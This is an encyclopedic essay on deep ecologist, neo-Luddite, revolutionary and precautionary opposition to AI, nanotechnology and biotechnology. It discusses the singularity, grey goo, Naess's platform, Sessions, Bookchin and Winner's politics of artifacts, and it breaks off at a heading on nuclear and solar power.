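# Deep Ecologist and Anti-Technology Opposition to AI, Nanotechnology and Biotechnology

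## The technologies, the singularity and who opposes them

Since the late 1980s a loose collection of philosophers, activists and scientists has argued that artificial intelligence (AI), nanotechnology and biotechnology lead to catastrophe by their nature, and that societies should control them tightly or give them up. Some base their case on the worth of wild nature, others on the harm that machines do to work and community, and a few are technologists alarmed by their own field. Their demands range from stopping certain lines of research to bringing down industrial civilisation. Their natural opponents are the transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings with the same technologies, and whose early, mostly libertarian American wing called itself extropian.

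### The technologies

AI covers a broad range of computing techniques that let machines do what takes intelligence in people. Much of the argument about catastrophe concerns a more powerful kind, which researchers call transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as future AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared this with three other definitions and found all four somewhat vague. They proposed "practically irreversible" change as the common core, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with whatever will, knowledge and resources it had. They give the example of electricity, because removing it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life.

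The term "transformative AI" covers any machine whose effects are large enough, whether or not it thinks like a person. Economists have since adopted it. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a September 2025 conference where they asked contributors to assume that such AI exists and work out what follows. One example they gave was the "country of geniuses in a data center" imagined by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

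Nanotechnology has two different meanings. The first is molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build products atom by atom. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word in this sense in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The second is the nanomaterials now on sale, which are particles, fibres and coatings that manufacturers add to sunscreens, paints and fabrics. They are usually less than 100 billionths of a metre across in at least one direction. They don't assemble anything, and any harm they do would come from being toxic to people or wildlife, as with a chemical. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that the word had come to cover a range of research almost unrelated to the original idea.

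Researchers have begun building atom by atom, on a very small scale. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, placed carbon atoms on silicon two at a time. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, cooled to about −269°C. Tall molecules stand on one silicon surface, each holding a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The operators remove the iodine with a voltage, switch the voltage off, and lower a flat silicon chip until the carbon bonds to a spot they have prepared on it. When they pull the chip back, the carbon detaches from the molecule. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts at placing a single pair, and the largest pattern, an X, contained 18 carbon atoms.

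*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment at the same company that removed atoms. The researchers redesigned the tool molecule, chiefly by replacing a germanium atom with a carbon atom, and it then removed silicon in all 163 trials under standard conditions. They used it to cut patterns of about ten atoms. So the basic chemical step works, but a team of people has to carry out each operation with a laboratory microscope, and they have not made a machine, let alone one that makes other machines.

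Biotechnology has gone furthest into ordinary life. Genetic engineering alters the genes of a living thing, either by inserting DNA from another organism or by editing the DNA already there, which has become common since 2012. Farmers have grown engineered crops commercially since the 1990s. Synthetic biology goes further by designing DNA. A researcher writes a sequence on a computer, a machine makes it from chemicals, and a cell uses it. In 2010 a team under the biologist Craig Venter put a complete laboratory-made genome into a bacterium, which lived and divided. An altered organism, unlike a faulty machine, can reproduce after it escapes, and much of the campaigning against its release is based on this risk.

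### The singularity

The singularity is the prediction that most alarms these opponents and most attracts transhumanists. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, large networks, very close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain.

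A greater intelligence would make progress faster, and part of that progress would be the creation of still greater intelligences, each arriving sooner than the last. The statistician I. J. Good had described this feedback loop in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". Vinge compares it to evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world over generations, while humans test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would have a similar advantage over us. Vinge calls its arrival the "singularity" because our models of the future would fail beyond that point.

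Vinge considered the singularity dangerous but not certain. He wrote in the abstract that "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," and he counted physical extinction as a possible result, though perhaps not the most frightening one. But if single nerve cells compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware might level off before it matched the brain's computing power, and the loop would never start.

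Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, turned the idea into an optimistic forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted machines of human-level intelligence in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, extrapolating from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the tendency of each generation of technology to speed up the making of the next. He expected people to merge with their machines, partly through nanorobots in the brain, and so share in the greater intelligence. Critics of technology could cite Vinge's version as a warning from an insider and Kurzweil's as a cheerful description of the replacement of nature that they feared.

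### Three meanings of "inherently catastrophic"

A person who calls a technology inherently catastrophic may mean that it will eventually go wrong by accident, that someone will use it for evil, or that it will do exactly what its makers intend, which is itself the catastrophe. These claims need different evidence, and refuting one may not refute the others.

The best-known accident is "grey goo". Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, defines it as the risk that self-copying nanorobots, operating on their own in nature, would quickly turn living matter across the globe into copies of themselves. Drexler sketched this worst case in 1986 but called it an "obsolete distraction" in 2004. He explained that molecular manufacturing does not need small free-living copiers, because a factory about as mobile as a desktop printer, with nanoscale parts fixed inside it, would be simpler and more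 efficient. Manufacturing would therefore give nobody a reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway copier requires. This is a strong reply to the fear of an accident, but a weaker one to the fear that someone might build a runaway copier on purpose, since no law of physics forbids one.

Drexler thought the real danger was that people would misuse powerful tools as states and companies competed, a danger that a perfectly reliable factory makes worse. The example raised in 2004 was a powerful weapon that is built with nanotechnology but does not copy itself.

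Jerry Mander, a former advertising executive who became one of the best-known critics of technology, put most bluntly the claim that a technology can do harm even when it works as intended. In a mid-1990s survey, available from the Anarchist Library as *The Neo-Luddites*, the writer and leading neo-Luddite Kirkpatrick Sale quotes Mander's argument that no nuclear power station can be "good", even if saints run it, because such a plant is by nature dangerous, expensive, large and centralising. This example still depends partly on the risk of accidents, whereas Sale's own complaint about computers requires neither accidents nor bad intentions. Sale holds that computers serve production, profit and power, and so drive society towards inequality and ecological collapse with more speed and efficiency every year. Safety engineering cannot answer this charge. Anyone who wants to rebut it has to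 argue about what a good society is, or show that the same machines could serve other ends.

### Five positions

Deep ecologists follow the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who named deep ecology in 1973. They believe that living nature has value apart from its use to people, so they think it is wrong to replace natural processes with technology, even when the technology works well for people.

Neo-Luddites object to what certain technologies do to communities and to political power. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning gave them a manifesto in 1990.

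Anti-technology revolutionaries see modern technologies and the institutions that depend on them as a single system that nobody can reform. Their main author is Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995.

Precaution campaigners make the narrower demand that a product's makers show it is safe before selling it or releasing it into the environment. Many do not oppose technology in general, and some fit awkwardly among the other opponents described here.

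Advocates of relinquishment ask people to give up certain fields of research because the worst outcome is too bad to risk. Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made this argument in a 2000 magazine article about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben made a related argument in 2003.

| Position | Who holds it | What they want stopped | By what means |
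|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ecology | Arne Naess, George Sessions | Growth and technologies that displace wild nature | A change of values, a smaller population, non-violent politics |
| Neo-Luddism | Chellis Glendinning, Kirkpatrick Sale, Jerry Mander | Nuclear, chemical, genetic, television and computer technologies | Refusal, political dismantling, small-scale alternatives |
| Anti-technology revolution | Theodore Kaczynski and followers | The whole technological system | Revolution, for some including violence |
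| Precaution | Jeremy Rifkin, the ETC Group | Release or sale of engineered organisms and nanomaterials not shown to be safe | Lawsuits, lobbying, moratoria |
| Relinquishment | Bill Joy, Bill McKibben | Selected research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | Agreed limits, with verification |

In practice the rows overlap. Sale's list of neo-Luddites includes both Sessions, the leading American proponent of deep ecology, and Rifkin, who campaigned against biotechnology from Washington.

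### The Luddites and those who took their name

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) describes them as skilled artisans who had served long apprenticeships, worked in homes and small shops, and set their own hours. Factory owners brought in wider, faster machines, hired unskilled people to run them, and cut both wages and quality. The workers first appealed to the owners through letters in the Nottingham newspapers. When that failed, they sent threats, and then went into the factories with hammers. They signed in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice said to have smashed his knitting frame, who probably never lived. Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, finds no sign of a real leader. The government sent in the army and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and several Luddites were hanged.

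The Luddites objected to particular machines in the hands of particular employers. The Spanish article *Luddismo y neo-luddismo* (2022) denies that they had any philosophy of technology. The neo-Luddites, who took up the name in the 1990s, had little besides a philosophy of technology. In a review of the literary scholar Steven Jones's book *Against Technology*, the physicist Park (2007) observes that neo-Luddites rarely act to save their jobs and usually act from ideology. Jones traces how an anonymous collective revolt became a matter of personal conviction, and how angry weavers came to symbolize the simple life, which had not been their goal.

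The contrast can be exaggerated. Sale points out that the first Luddites also felt the character of their whole society changing, and knew the old ways better than any later admirer. Glendinning's manifesto said that neo-Luddites were "not anti-technology", though Gizmodo's *The Many Faces of Neo-Luddism* notes that it also called for dismantling television and computers. Some who use the name today have returned to the older complaint. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist and self-described Luddite, told NPR that true Luddites oppose technology "being used to exploit people", an objection to owners that could be resolved without shutting down the machines.

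### Whether this is a social movement

Sociologists use "social movement" more strictly than newspapers do. *The concept of social movement* (Diani, 1992) compares the main definitions in the field and arrives at three requirements: an informal network of many people or groups, their involvement in a political or cultural conflict, and a collective identity that both members and outsiders recognise. Single organisations and isolated protests do not qualify. Neither do coalitions, because their partners cooperate for advantage and need not share anything after the campaign ends. A movement can be inactive for years and still count as one if its collective identity survives. The later textbook definition by Donatella della Porta and Diani, reproduced in Commons Library's *What is a Social Movement?*, also requires clearly identified opponents.

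None of this requires a leader, so the opposition's lack of one doesn't settle whether it was a movement. It is harder to establish that its members shared an identity. Some did see themselves as a group. In 1993 the Foundation for Deep Ecology in San Francisco brought critics of technology together in a network that Mander coordinated with Helena Norberg-Hodge, a campaigner for traditional culture in the Himalayan region of Ladakh, and many of its members accepted the neo-Luddite label. Sale's survey is much broader, covering American asbestos victims, French farmers blocking roads, and the half a million people who demonstrated in the Indian state of Karnataka in October 1993 against new trade rules. Sale calls their spirit Luddite but gives little sign that they would have done so themselves, and concedes that this is "not yet an ordered movement, perhaps".

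Whether these opponents form a movement depends on the definition. Diani quotes John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, who define a movement as a set of opinions and beliefs in favour of social change, which would include nearly everyone in Sale's survey. Charles Tilly required a sustained public challenge to those in power, backed by demonstrations, which fits the Indian farmers better than the San Francisco essayists. The San Francisco circle has a fair claim to be a movement by Diani's own definition, while the wider opposition looks more like several movements with some enemies in common. The revolutionaries are the hardest to include. Neo-Luddites who met at a Quaker meeting house in Barnesville, Ohio, in April 1996, the month the FBI arrested Kaczynski, rejected violence in their manifesto.

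## The deep ecologist case against replacing nature with technology

Deep ecology gives the fullest philosophical form to the idea that a technology can do harm by working exactly as intended. Naess first presented deep ecology in September 1972 at a conference of futurologists in Bucharest. *Deep Ecology in Bucharest* (Anker, 2008) describes a meeting dominated by people who expected better technology and management to solve the ecological crisis without any change in ethics or politics. One Romanian speaker, Licinius Ciplea, argued that better technology and management could supply enough natural resources for the whole world. Naess's listeners took his lecture as an attack on this outlook.

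### Shallow and deep ecology

*The Shallow and the Deep, Long-Range Ecology Movement. A Summary* (Naess, 1973) defines the shallow movement as a fight against pollution and resource depletion whose central aim is the health and affluence of people in developed countries. Deep ecologists join that fight but have six further commitments. They see living things as knots in a net of relations, each partly made up of its links to the others. They hold that all forms of life have an equal right "to live and blossom", at least in principle, since any real way of living involves some killing. They also favour diversity, complex economies and local self-government, and oppose the domination of one class or nation by another.

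Naess noted that reducing pollution can conflict with reducing inequality. If anti-pollution equipment raises the price of necessities, it widens the gap between rich and poor. A shallow ecologist can still count the equipment as a success because it reduces pollution, but a deep ecologist also has to count the increase in inequality.

Naess's definition of shallow ecology doesn't mention technology, and a government could fight pollution just as well by banning cars. The Environment & Society Portal nevertheless equates shallow ecology with one-sided technological approaches to environmental problems, an association that comes from the people Naess was arguing with in Bucharest. In the original lecture, which survives only in Romanian translation, he said that physics since Newton had given people a feeling of competence, even of mastery, while the study of ecosystems had given them a feeling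 of profound ignorance. He thought this feeling was new in Western culture and a reason for restraint.

### The platform and what Naess wanted from technology

On a camping trip in Death Valley in April 1984, Næss and George Sessions, a California philosophy teacher, reduced their principles to eight points. Næss and Sessions (1984) begin *Basic Principles of Deep Ecology* with the claim that the flourishing of human and nonhuman life has value in itself, regardless of how useful nonhuman life is to people. They use "life" loosely, to include rivers and landscapes. They also quote the view that this value exists whether or not any conscious being is aware of it.

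Their second point is that the richness and diversity of life are also valuable, and their third is that people have no right to reduce them "except to satisfy vital needs". They deliberately left "vital" vague, and accepted that some Arctic peoples now need snowmobiles. Their fifth point is that people already interfere too much with the rest of nature. They accepted some interference, since other species also modify their surroundings, but wanted wilderness areas large enough for new species to keep evolving. Their sixth point is that economic, technological and ideological structures must change.

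Deep ecology offers a programme for judging and limiting technology. In 1973 Naess called for an "exponential growth of technical skill and invention", though in directions that governments were not then funding consistently. The commentary on the deep ecology platform goes further and recommends advanced technology, defined as techniques that serve the basic goals of each culture. By this definition, a small water turbine could be more advanced than a nuclear reactor if its users' main goal is to run their own affairs. In *Ecosophy, technology, and lifestyle*, Naess (2009) held that Aristotelians, Buddhists and Confucians would all condemn mankind's present role on the planet because it conflicts with their order of values.

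None of this amounts to a ban on genetic engineering or AI. Other deep ecologists, Sessions above all, turned these principles against particular technologies.

### The argument and its premises

Their argument has four steps:

1. Wild nature has value of its own, whether or not anyone uses it or notices it.
2. Part of that value lies in its wildness, in having evolved and in ordering itself, so a designed substitute cannot fully make up for its loss.
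3. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI replace evolved life with things that people design.
4. These technologies therefore destroy value even when they work as intended.

The platform's third point turns this conclusion into a prohibition, with an exception for vital needs. Sessions (1995) stated in *Postmodernism, Environmental Justice, and the Demise of the Ecology Movement?* that when needs conflict, the vital needs of other species come before the nonvital needs of people.

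Naess did not claim to prove the first premise. He wrote that ecologists' knowledge had inspired the movement's norms but that nobody could derive them from ecology by logic or induction. He thought the equal right to live was obvious to someone who works among wild plants and animals. In a well-known 1973 thought experiment by the Australian philosopher Richard Routley, the last human alive destroys every other living thing before dying. No person suffers, yet most people feel that it would be wrong, which suggests that they value other life for itself.

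James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist once drawn to deep ecology, takes the opposite view. His *Reconciling Humans, Nature and Technology* (2003) argues that only intelligent life gives nature meaning, so a world without people would be largely meaningless until dolphins or apes developed more abstract thought. No measurement can settle this disagreement. Readers who share Routley's intuition still have to decide how much the loss of a wild species weighs against, say, a cure for malaria. The thought experiment doesn't help with that because nobody in it benefits from the destruction.

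The second premise depends on what wildness means. *Wildness, Cyborgs, and Our Ecological Future* (Sessions, 2006) defines a wild thing as "self-willed" rather than untouched, a definition taken from Henry David Thoreau by way of the writer Jack Turner. This definition helps Sessions answer the philosopher Steven Vogel, who had argued that no independent nature remains to protect because people have been altering nature for as long as they have existed. Sessions argues that wildness comes in degrees. New York's Central Park has little of it and the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge has a great deal, although people have affected both. He adds that land can recover its wildness as human influence fades, as he believes parts of the Amazon did after earlier civilisations there collapsed.

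The third premise is the weakest, because much of what these technologies replace was never wild. A soybean with an added gene replaces one that farmers had bred for thousands of years. A program that drafts letters replaces a clerk's work. The argument applies only where designed things displace wild ones. Turner's immediate worries, transgenic forests and salmon, are such cases.

The salmon example also shows why safety engineering does not answer the objection. Suppose a company designs a fish that grows fast, is safe to eat and harms no other species, and a government stocks every river with it until the wild salmon is gone. The fish would pass any reasonable safety test. A deep ecologist would still say that something valuable had been lost, and making the fish healthier or better suited to its river would only make the replacement more complete. Engineers could make farmed fish sterile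 so that accidental escapes did not matter, but here the government is replacing the wild salmon on purpose. To answer the objection, someone would have to deny that wildness has value, or show that the technology leaves wild nature alone or that a vital need is at stake.

Sessions often combines the argument from nature's value with a second argument, that wild ecosystems keep every species alive, including ours. If someone built a substitute that maintained the air, water and soil, only the argument from value would still hold.

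### Sessions on cyborgs and the replacement of the biosphere

In 2006 Sessions complained that environmental philosophers had stopped discussing the "cybernetic/technological replacement of the biosphere". His main target was Donna Haraway, whose "Cyborg Manifesto" of the 1980s welcomed the blurring of boundaries between animals, people and machines. He saw her as heir to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who imagined humanity enclosing the Earth in an artificial environment. Sessions thought Haraway wanted women to escape discrimination by giving up their organic origins and becoming part machine, and that racial differences would disappear in the same way. He expected the result to be sameness, although Haraway's admirers speak of celebrating difference.

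His reading of Haraway is open to doubt. He writes that she favours bioengineering, nanotechnology and "presumably even" the copying of brains into computers, so he is partly guessing. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman reads her manifesto in almost the opposite way. In *The Singularity*, Zimmerman (2008) places it at the height of the nuclear arms race, when Haraway feared that the Western dream of overcoming all difference would end in annihilation. He counts her among the feminists who resist calls to abandon the human body.

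Sessions's case is stronger against the people who did want to replace nature with technology. He cites the philosopher Keekok Lee, who considers technologies that erase the distinction between the natural and the artificial to be the most serious global ecological threat. Sessions also distinguishes theoretical science, which he supports, from many of its applications. But he attributes his conclusion that an artificial world would seal the fate of humanity and the Earth to the world's scientists, though the 1992 joint statements he quotes are about population growth, lost forests, warming and extinction.

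Sessions (2014), in *Deep Ecology, New Conservation, and the Anthropocene Worldview*, accuses a wider group of seeking "mastery over Nature". It includes the architect Buckminster Fuller, who regarded the Earth as a spaceship for people to pilot, and the ecologist Daniel Botkin, who expected the nature of the 21st century to be one "that we make". Sessions adds that replacing nature would harm people. He draws on Paul Shepard, a writer on human ecology, who believed that children have a genetic need to bond with wild places and do not fully mature unless they do. If Shepard is right, even people who care only about human welfare have a reason to oppose replacing nature with technology. Sessions also wonders whether his opponents suffer from a fear of living nature, which he calls "biophobia", but he offers no evidence that they do, and having this fear wouldn't make them wrong.

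### Bell joins the singularity to mass extinction

Sessions wrote for other environmental philosophers, but James John Bell, a writer with an environmental information group in Chicago, made a similar complaint in an article for activists. It first appeared in the *Earth First! Journal* in late 2001 and then in the *Earth Island Journal*. Ray Kurzweil's website republished it in May 2002.

Bell (2002), in *Technotopia and the Death of Nature*, defines the singularity as the point at which technology and nature become one, a broader idea than Vinge's, which concerned superhuman intelligence. He bases his case on growth trends. The number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 18 months, and the ability to identify and use genetic information was doubling every 12 to 24 months, a trend the writer Stewart Brand called Monsanto's Law. Dan Eder, a scientist at Boeing, had fitted a curve to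 10,000 years of human population growth that reached infinity in 2035. Bell notes that an infinite population is impossible, but repeats Eder's speculation that artificial life might start to multiply just as biological life reached its limits.

Bell contrasts this growth with the decline of other species. Biologists expected up to a fifth of all species to disappear within 30 years, and in a 1998 poll of the American Institute of Biological Sciences, 70% of respondents believed that a mass extinction had begun. Meanwhile, more than 60% of the food in American grocery stores contained engineered ingredients. Bell concludes that nature and technology are competing as well as combining, and that ultimately "there could be only one winner."

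Bell's evidence shows that the two trends happened together, but not that one caused the other. He himself blames extinction on resource extraction, industrial agriculture, introduced animals and population growth, all of which began before anyone had engineered a gene. To connect the trends, he would need to show, for example, that computers and biotechnology speed up the clearing of land, and he doesn't. He also carelessly credits Bill Joy with the belief that humanity has a 30 to 50% chance of extinction, when Joy was reporting estimates by the philosopher John Leslie and by Kurzweil. Still, Bell gave environmentalists a reason to care about a prediction that until then had mostly interested programmers, because even a singularity that went well for people might leave no room for anything else.

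### Three hard cases

A gene drive is an engineered piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of about half. It can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Mosquitoes, which arrived in Hawaii on ships in the 19th century, carry a form of malaria that has helped wipe out many native birds. Suppose biologists could save the remaining birds with a gene drive that made the mosquitoes infertile.

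The platform's first two points support saving the birds, and Sessions accepts some management of wild areas as an emergency measure, partly because of invasive species. Turner is stricter and thinks management and wildness are incompatible. Much depends on which animal the biologists alter. A drive that eliminates the island's mosquitoes disappears along with them, and the forest can then be left alone. A drive that gave the birds resistance to malaria would leave a designed gene in all their descendants, making the species it saved less wild. The mosquito drive, however, might spread to continents where the insect is native. The argument therefore rules out some gene drives but not others, which makes it more useful than a flat refusal, though many campaigners wanted it to rule out more.

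Biologists use AI to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. The deep ecologist argument allows this, because counting leopards does not replace them. The objection begins when the same system decides which animals to move, breed or shoot. Hughes noted in 2003 that scientists were already tracking wolves, elephants and crocodiles by radio, and he looked forward to tiny tags on almost everything and a planet-wide ecosystem under constant management. Turner would regard such animals as no longer wild, however well they were doing. The objection here is to a way of using AI, so the platform would apply to a chess program or a system that reads X-rays only because of the electricity and materials it needs.

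A machine with its own interests is the hardest case for deep ecologists, because it threatens the contrast between living nature and dead machinery. In a sidebar to Bell's article, the journalist Gar Smith quotes Kurzweil's prediction that within 20 years computers would be "conscious, feeling beings" deserving the same rights as people. Deep ecologists hold that rivers have value, so they cannot dismiss such a machine for not being made of flesh. But being conscious would not give it value either, since they do not think value depends on consciousness. A machine that set its own goals might qualify if value comes from being self-willed. It would not qualify if value comes from having evolved, but that standard also casts doubt on the standing of domesticated species such as dogs and wheat.

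Naess's list of deep ecological habits, reprinted in Low Tech Institute's *Arne Naess’s Deep Ecology* (2016), contains a possible answer. He recommends a tendency to protect wild species when their interests conflict with those of pets. A feeling machine could have the status of a pet, with interests that count but give way to those of wild creatures. This is hard to reconcile with the platform's commentary, in which no form of life ranks above another. It also leaves a larger problem. If millions of such machines lived good lives, replacing a forest with them would trade one kind of value for another, and the argument as it stands gives no way to tell when that trade is wrong.

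### Bookchin, Guha and the ecomodernists

Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist who called his own philosophy social ecology, attacked deep ecology as vague and misanthropic in a 1987 speech to the American Greens. He argued that "all ecological problems are social problems", that people learned to dominate nature by dominating each other, and that blaming humanity as a species excuses the powerful. He was also hopeful about technology, and once described its potential as virtually unlimited. He saw human culture as a "second nature" that had evolved from the first, and wanted the two to combine in a "free nature" guided by reason.

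Deep ecologists answered both parts. They could answer the charge of misanthropy by saying that the platform begins with the value of human as well as nonhuman life, although its call for a substantially smaller human population made the charge easy to believe. On technology, Sessions cites the political scientist Robyn Eckersley, who feared that Bookchin's philosophy would license people to "seize the helm of evolution", and the philosopher Frederick Bender, who thought "free nature" meant managing the entire planet. Bender also argued that people put themselves above nature before they began to dominate one another. John Clark, a leading social ecologist, objected in *A Dialogue with Arne Naess on Social Ecology and Deep Ecology (1988–1997)* (Clark, 2010) that he had tried to show social ecology was not human-centred in significant ways.

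Bookchin had found a gap in the deep ecology platform. Naess's 1973 principles included opposition to class domination, but the 1984 platform does not. Naess preferred separate movements for ecology, peace and social justice, allied within a wider Green movement. But Bookchin's remedy does not answer the objection to replacing nature with technology, because a laboratory owned by its workers could put engineered salmon in a river just as a company could.

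In a 1989 essay, the Indian historian Ramachandra Guha argued that deep ecology was an American movement for preserving wilderness and that it did harm when exported. He said India's tiger reserves moved resources directly from the poor to the rich, because villagers lost land that tourists then enjoyed. He thought the world's real ecological dangers were militarisation and overconsumption by the rich, and that the contrast between human-centred and nature-centred ethics had little to do with either.

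Sessions replied that his own book with Bill Devall, which Guha cites, criticises overconsumption, and that the Indian physicist Vandana Shiva considers the protection of wild habitat essential to the poor. But he conceded that Guha had "touched a nerve" on the eviction of local people. In the late 1980s Naess had suggested leaving a third of the Earth as uninhabited wilderness. In 1991 he answered that large reserves without people were necessary in countries like the United States, where people consume so much, but that in poorer countries much of the protection could come from people living traditionally in thinly settled areas. This substantial concession does not solve Guha's hardest case. A family that clears forest to eat has a vital need, and so do the tigers, so the rule that puts the vital needs of animals before the nonvital needs of people does not settle the conflict.

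Ecomodernists accept that wild nature is worth saving and argue that technology is the way to save it. *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), by the American policy writers Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus and others, argues that people can leave more of the Earth alone if they live in cities and get more food and energy from less land. Hughes had earlier argued that engineered crops could need less land, pesticide and fertiliser. The biologist E. O. Wilson, a hero to many conservationists, expected such crops to help feed ten billion people and hoped that reserves might eventually cover half the planet.

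This objection challenges the third premise, since a field of designed wheat may keep a wild forest standing somewhere else. Sessions, who had criticised Shellenberger and Nordhaus in 2014, answers that such people want to keep high consumption and endless growth, and that redesigning industry to deal with climate change would leave the other causes of extinction in place. This is a serious worry, because a farmer who can grow more on each hectare may clear more land to sell the extra crop. Whether this happens depends on land and markets and may differ between crops, but Sessions treats the question as settled by the outlook of the people he criticises.

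Naess was more willing to cooperate. In *Deep Ecology in the Line of Fire* (1995), he replied to the geographer Martin Lewis, whose *Green Delusions* (1992) had made much the same case and who later signed the manifesto. Naess was encouraged that such a harsh critic agreed with deep ecologists on enough for "warm cooperation". But they disagreed about means. Lewis put his hopes in big industrial companies, and Naess could not see the result as a green society.

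### Zimmerman on the singularity as a religious idea

Zimmerman once promoted Martin Heidegger's critique of technology as a foundation for deep ecology, but stopped after learning how close Heidegger had been to the Nazis. In his 2008 article on the singularity, he traces the wish to replace nature to the Christian doctrine of theosis, which holds that God became human so that humans could become like God.

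He traces the idea through three stages. Saint Paul expected God to transform the human body and the whole suffering creation with it. Martin Luther still thought this could come only as a gift, since people could not raise themselves by their own efforts. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, trained as a Lutheran theologian, described human history as the process by which God becomes fully conscious, as mind comes to know itself in nature. On this reading, Kurzweil keeps Hegel's story but gives the central role to machines descended from us. Kurzweil expects them to fill the matter of the universe with intelligence until it "wakes up", which he describes as about as close to God as he can imagine.

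Hegel wrote that great historical figures must trample many an innocent flower on their way. Zimmerman worries that someone who thinks the universe itself is striving to become conscious could excuse the end of humanity in the same way. He also cites the historian David Noble's argument that technologists who want to transcend the human condition have little interest in ordinary human needs.

Many transhumanists deny that their forecasts have any religious content, and one answered such criticism by saying that people want bodies that suffer less and last longer, which is hardly contempt for the body. Religious origins also wouldn't make the forecasts false. Vinge's argument that faster minds would build still faster ones depends on facts about computers and brains, not on theology. Zimmerman's history is more useful for showing how much the two sides disagree about what has value. Kurzweil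 calls the matter that intelligence would transform "dumb", while Naess and Sessions hold that the rivers and mountains made of it are valuable as they are.

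## The neo-Luddite case that technologies are not neutral

The deep ecologist argument persuades only people who value wild nature for its own sake. Neo-Luddites can appeal to more people, because they argue that some machines concentrate power and break up communities no matter who owns them, which should worry anyone who cares about democracy or family life. They put much of their effort into attacking most people's assumption that a machine is a neutral tool that does good or harm depending on how people use it.

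### Glendinning's manifesto

Chellis Glendinning came to the subject through 20 years of bad health, which she blamed on the contraceptive pill and the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stop the World*. For her book *When Technology Wounds* (1990), she interviewed other people who had fallen ill after exposure to a technology, including asbestos workers and soldiers who had watched atomic tests. In March 1990 she published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*, which is now available from The Anarchist Library.

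She begins by saying that neo-Luddites oppose technologies that are "at root, destructive of human lives and communities", not technology itself, which she considers part of human creativity. She then argues that all technologies are political, because powerful people shape them to serve their own interests. Television entertains families, but it also gives corporations a way to expand their markets and influence opinion. Finally, she warns people against judging a technology by what it does for them. People who say they couldn't live without a word processor overlook the workers poisoned in electronics plants and the power that companies gain from databases only they can use.

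Her programme calls for dismantling six kinds of technology.

| Technology | Glendinning's reasons |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | Disease and death at every stage of the fuel cycle |
| Chemical | Synthetic, often poisonous substances and lasting waste |
| Genetic engineering | Dangerous mutagens and unprecedented risks once released |
| Television | Centralised control of minds, damage to community life, pollution |
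| Electromagnetic | Radiation that causes stress and disease |
| Computer | Disease and death in manufacture and use, more centralised power, less direct experience of life |

This list is hard to reconcile with her claim not to oppose technology. "Chemical technologies" could cover most medicines, and "electromagnetic technologies" could cover the wiring for the solar and wind power she recommends. Her reasons also differ in kind. Whether radiation from electrical equipment makes people ill is a medical question, and she offers no evidence on it in the manifesto. Her complaint that computers centralise power is political, and it would still apply if manufacturers stopped poisoning their workers.

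Glendinning did not think governments could solve the problem by regulating technologies such as pesticides or nuclear weapons one at a time. She wanted a new worldview, and technologies that their users design, on a scale they can understand and in a form they can later change. Her examples included community solar, wind and water power, organic farming and methods of resolving conflict.

### How a machine can have politics

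Glendinning credits Mander with the claim that technologies are political, but the American political scientist Langdon Winner defended it more carefully. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people.

Sometimes people settle a political dispute by choosing a design. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines, which unskilled workers could run, made worse castings at a higher cost, but McCormick kept them for three years, long enough to destroy the skilled workers' union. Winner's best-known example comes from Robert Caro's biography of the New York planner Robert Moses. By Caro's account, Moses built the bridges over his Long Island parkways too low for buses, to keep poor and black people away. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later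 objected that the rules already barred buses from those roads.

A design can also shift power without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks a row of tomatoes in one pass. It saved five to seven dollars a ton, but cost more than $50,000 and suited only large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. A smaller, cheaper machine might have kept many of the growers in business, though it would not have saved the pickers' jobs.

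Winner also makes a stronger claim, that some technologies are "inherently political" and leave no such room for redesign. His plainest example is the atom bomb, which requires a strict chain of command whether the country that has it is a democracy or a dictatorship. Other technologies suit a particular kind of authority very well but do not require it. He also distinguishes authority inside a technical system from authority in the society around it. For example, a ship may need a captain, but a country with ships can still elect its government.

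### Nuclear power and local solar power

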